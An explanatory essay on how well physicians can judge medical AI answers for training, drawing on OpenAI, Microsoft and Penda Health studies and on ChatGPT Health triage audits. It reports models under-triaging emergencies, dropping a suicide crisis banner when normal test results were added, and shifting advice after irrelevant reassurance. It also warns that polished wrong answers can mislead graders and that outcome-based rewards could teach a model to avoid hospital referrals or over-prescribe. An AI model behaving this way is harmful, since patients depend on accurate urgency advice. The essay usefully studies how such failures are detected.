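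In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison on ordinary health questions, one group of physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a second group compared these with models' answers. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, the second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' for accuracy, completeness, communication and help with health decisions. They also found fewer specific faults in the model's answers, such as missing a warning sign or failing to ask for context.

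Microsoft tested a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate what is wrong. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results alongside a paper in *Science*. The figures here come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and web search, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

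凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the specialists who would normally handle the hardest cases took no part. It also attributes much of the ability of Microsoft's diagnostic system to better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. The cases were simulated, so the results don't show that patients would do better.

Microsoft could score its system against a known diagnosis, so nobody had to judge which answer was better. OpenAI's result depends on physicians being able to recognise when an answer is better than one their colleagues wrote. If they can't, the comparison shows only which answers they preferred.

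### Recognising an answer one could not have written

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. When a young woman has repeated attacks of unexplained stomach pain, a generalist searching through thousands of diseases may never think of acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited one. If a model suggests it, the generalist has only that disease to compare with the facts, and can look up the symptoms and learn within minutes that a urine test during an attack can confirm it.

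This only works if some fact can show which answer is right. No test shows whether an 80-year-old with cancer and heart failure should have chemotherapy, and judging a treatment plan for such a patient takes nearly as much knowledge as writing one.

Even if a model is better on average, physicians can be right where it is wrong, and the model could learn most from physicians' labels in those cases. If MAI-DxO's successes and the physicians' were independent, the physicians would be right and MAI-DxO wrong in 0.17 × 0.36, or about 6%, of the hardest cases, and in 0.20 × 0.47, or about 9%, of the emergency cases. The true shares are probably lower, because the same cases tend to be hard for both.

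As a model improves, the two answers in a preference pair also come to differ in finer points, which makes the better one harder to pick. If a clinician picks it with probability q, the label provides this many bits of information:

$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A label that is right 82% of the time, the rough estimate for one of ClinAlign's physicians, provides 0.32 bits of information. At 60% accuracy it provides 0.03 bits, so a developer would need about 11 times as many labels to learn the same amount. At 50% it provides none, and below that, a developer who takes the labels at face value trains the model in the wrong direction.

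Lack of specialist knowledge lowers q, and looking things up only partly makes up for it. Even with textbooks and web search, Microsoft's generalists got 64% of the hardest cases wrong. Lack of time also lowers q. If an answer cites five studies and a physician spends three minutes on each, checking them takes 15 minutes, nearly three times as long as ClinAlign's physicians spent on a whole example.

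Fluent writing is more dangerous than fatigue because it can push q below 50%. A tired grader picks at random, but a grader who trusts a confident tone will repeatedly pick the polished wrong answer, and so will her colleagues.

### How often clinicians catch errors

In Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbots' medical answers, first-pass annotators missed most of the errors that experts later confirmed. GPT-5 wrote many of the comments that guided the experts, so AI helped find overlooked errors, but the study doesn't show how many the experts would have found without that help.

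Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides evidence on how clinicians treat AI advice at work. Its assistant, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o inside the patient record and shows a red alert when a clinician's notes or plans look unsafe. In a randomized trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe to some degree.

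Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 484 of those came from visits in which the clinician followed some or all of the advice, so ignoring the alerts doesn't fully explain the unjustified decisions. Some clinicians may have misjudged the advice, and others may have had no time to act on it. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for less time than physicians, so paid physician graders might do better.

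An earlier Penda study compared clinicians with and without the alerts, though it tested whether they corrected their own errors rather than an AI's. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to the alerts and ran the system silently for the rest. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software more reliable and coached clinicians to use it. The share fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts but stayed at 40% in the other.

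A developer who gives graders an AI critic should therefore also give them time to act on what it flags. Graders should record their own verdict before they see the critic's, because otherwise they are no longer an independent check on errors that the critic and the trained model share. Planting known errors in some answers would show how many the graders find alone, how many more they find with the critic's help, and how often the critic leads them to flag a correct statement.

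### What doctors' standards revealed about ChatGPT Health

Doctors can still expose a model's serious failures when they set the standard before seeing its answers. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, three physicians first used published guidelines to decide independently how urgent each case was, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. Judged against that standard, 52% of ChatGPT Health's responses to emergencies under-triaged the case.

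The clearest failure didn't depend on a fine judgment of urgency. A 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. All 16 responses included a banner with a crisis line when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but none of the 16 did when it also included normal test results. Any doctor can see that normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer, even if the model knows more medicine than the doctor does.

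Graders can also find faults by comparing a model's recommendations for the same case with and without an added remark, such as a friend's reassurance, even if they don't know the best recommendation. In borderline cases, adding such a remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although most of the new recommendations were still acceptable.

The 52% figure is more open to dispute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose replication showed how much the result depends on the answer format, also had a physician review 15 contested answers. The physician's own urgency rating fell within the original study's accepted range for only six of them. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department, and most of the misses involved asthma. The review shows that three physicians working from the same guidelines can agree closely on a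 standard that a fourth would reject. It doesn't overturn that standard, because it is one doctor's view of answers selected for being contentious.

The triage failures are consistent with OpenAI's comparison, partly because the models differ. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini in January 2026, while GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May. A model can also beat physicians on average and still make dangerous mistakes. Xiao and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency on 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. Four bad answers in 50 would hardly change an average rating, so developers need separate results for emergencies.

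### What Penda measured

If clinicians' opinions become unreliable, a developer could instead reward a model when patients get better. The Penda studies measured both opinions and outcomes, but they did not use outcomes to train a model.

| Measure | Study | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | Korom and colleagues | 35% | 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | Korom and colleagues | 57% | 49% |
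| Patients not feeling better after eight days | Korom and colleagues | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Death or hospitalization | Agweyu and colleagues | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report, and only those two differences were statistically significant.

A panel of 108 physicians used the records of 5,666 visits to judge whether each visit contained an error, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Their ratings were still useful for comparing clinicians with and without AI Consult, because random mistakes affect both groups alike and average out over thousands of ratings.

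However, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the physician raters found 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that a language model may favour notes that another language model has checked. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

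Agweyu and colleagues also found better notes and treatment plans, but no significant change in patient outcomes. One of the researchers, Alastair Denniston, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up on their own. For these patients, even clearly better decisions make little difference to the outcome.

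### Why outcomes are hard to train on

Serious harm is rare, so it takes a great many patients to detect a change. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm. Cutting treatment failure by a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%, would take about 17,000 patients in each group to detect. Cutting deaths and hospitalizations by a fifth, from 0.35% to 0.28%, would take about 100,000 in each. And this only compares two versions of a system, whereas reinforcement learning has to compare thousands of individual answers.

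GRPO makes those comparisons by scoring several answers to the same question. A patient can follow only one piece of advice, so nobody learns what would have happened with the others. The developer has to compare different patients, which introduces confounding. Patients whom a model sends to hospital die more often than those it tells to stay at home, because they are sicker, so a model rewarded for survival could learn to send fewer people to hospital.

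Randomization helps, but even the Kenyan trial needed adjustment. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds were 23% lower, and both results are consistent with no effect. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, which may explain some of the difference between the raw and adjusted results. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

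The results also arrive late. A judge model can grade an answer in seconds, but treatment failure in the trial took up to 14 days to show, and a missed cancer may take years. By then the developer has probably replaced the model that gave the advice. Outcomes are also weak evidence of whether the advice was good when clinicians follow only part of it, as they did with most of the red alerts.

Some outcomes would be misleading rewards even if they were available immediately. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier to leave with a prescription. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could learn to recommend drugs they don't need. About 60% of patients also had no follow-up data, and those who answered the phone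 may have differed from those who didn't.

Outcomes are more useful for choosing which cases clinicians should examine. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the first study, including two deaths. One of the patients who died was an infant with low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended oxygen in a red alert, but the clinician may never have seen it. A reward based on survival would have penalized that advice. People had to read the record to see that the advice was right and that the failure was in getting it to the clinician.

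Such reviews are affordable because serious events are rare. The randomized trial recorded 33 deaths and hospitalizations. If two physicians each spent two hours reviewing each one, at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $13,200. Each case in which the advice was wrong or missing could then become a test for the next model.
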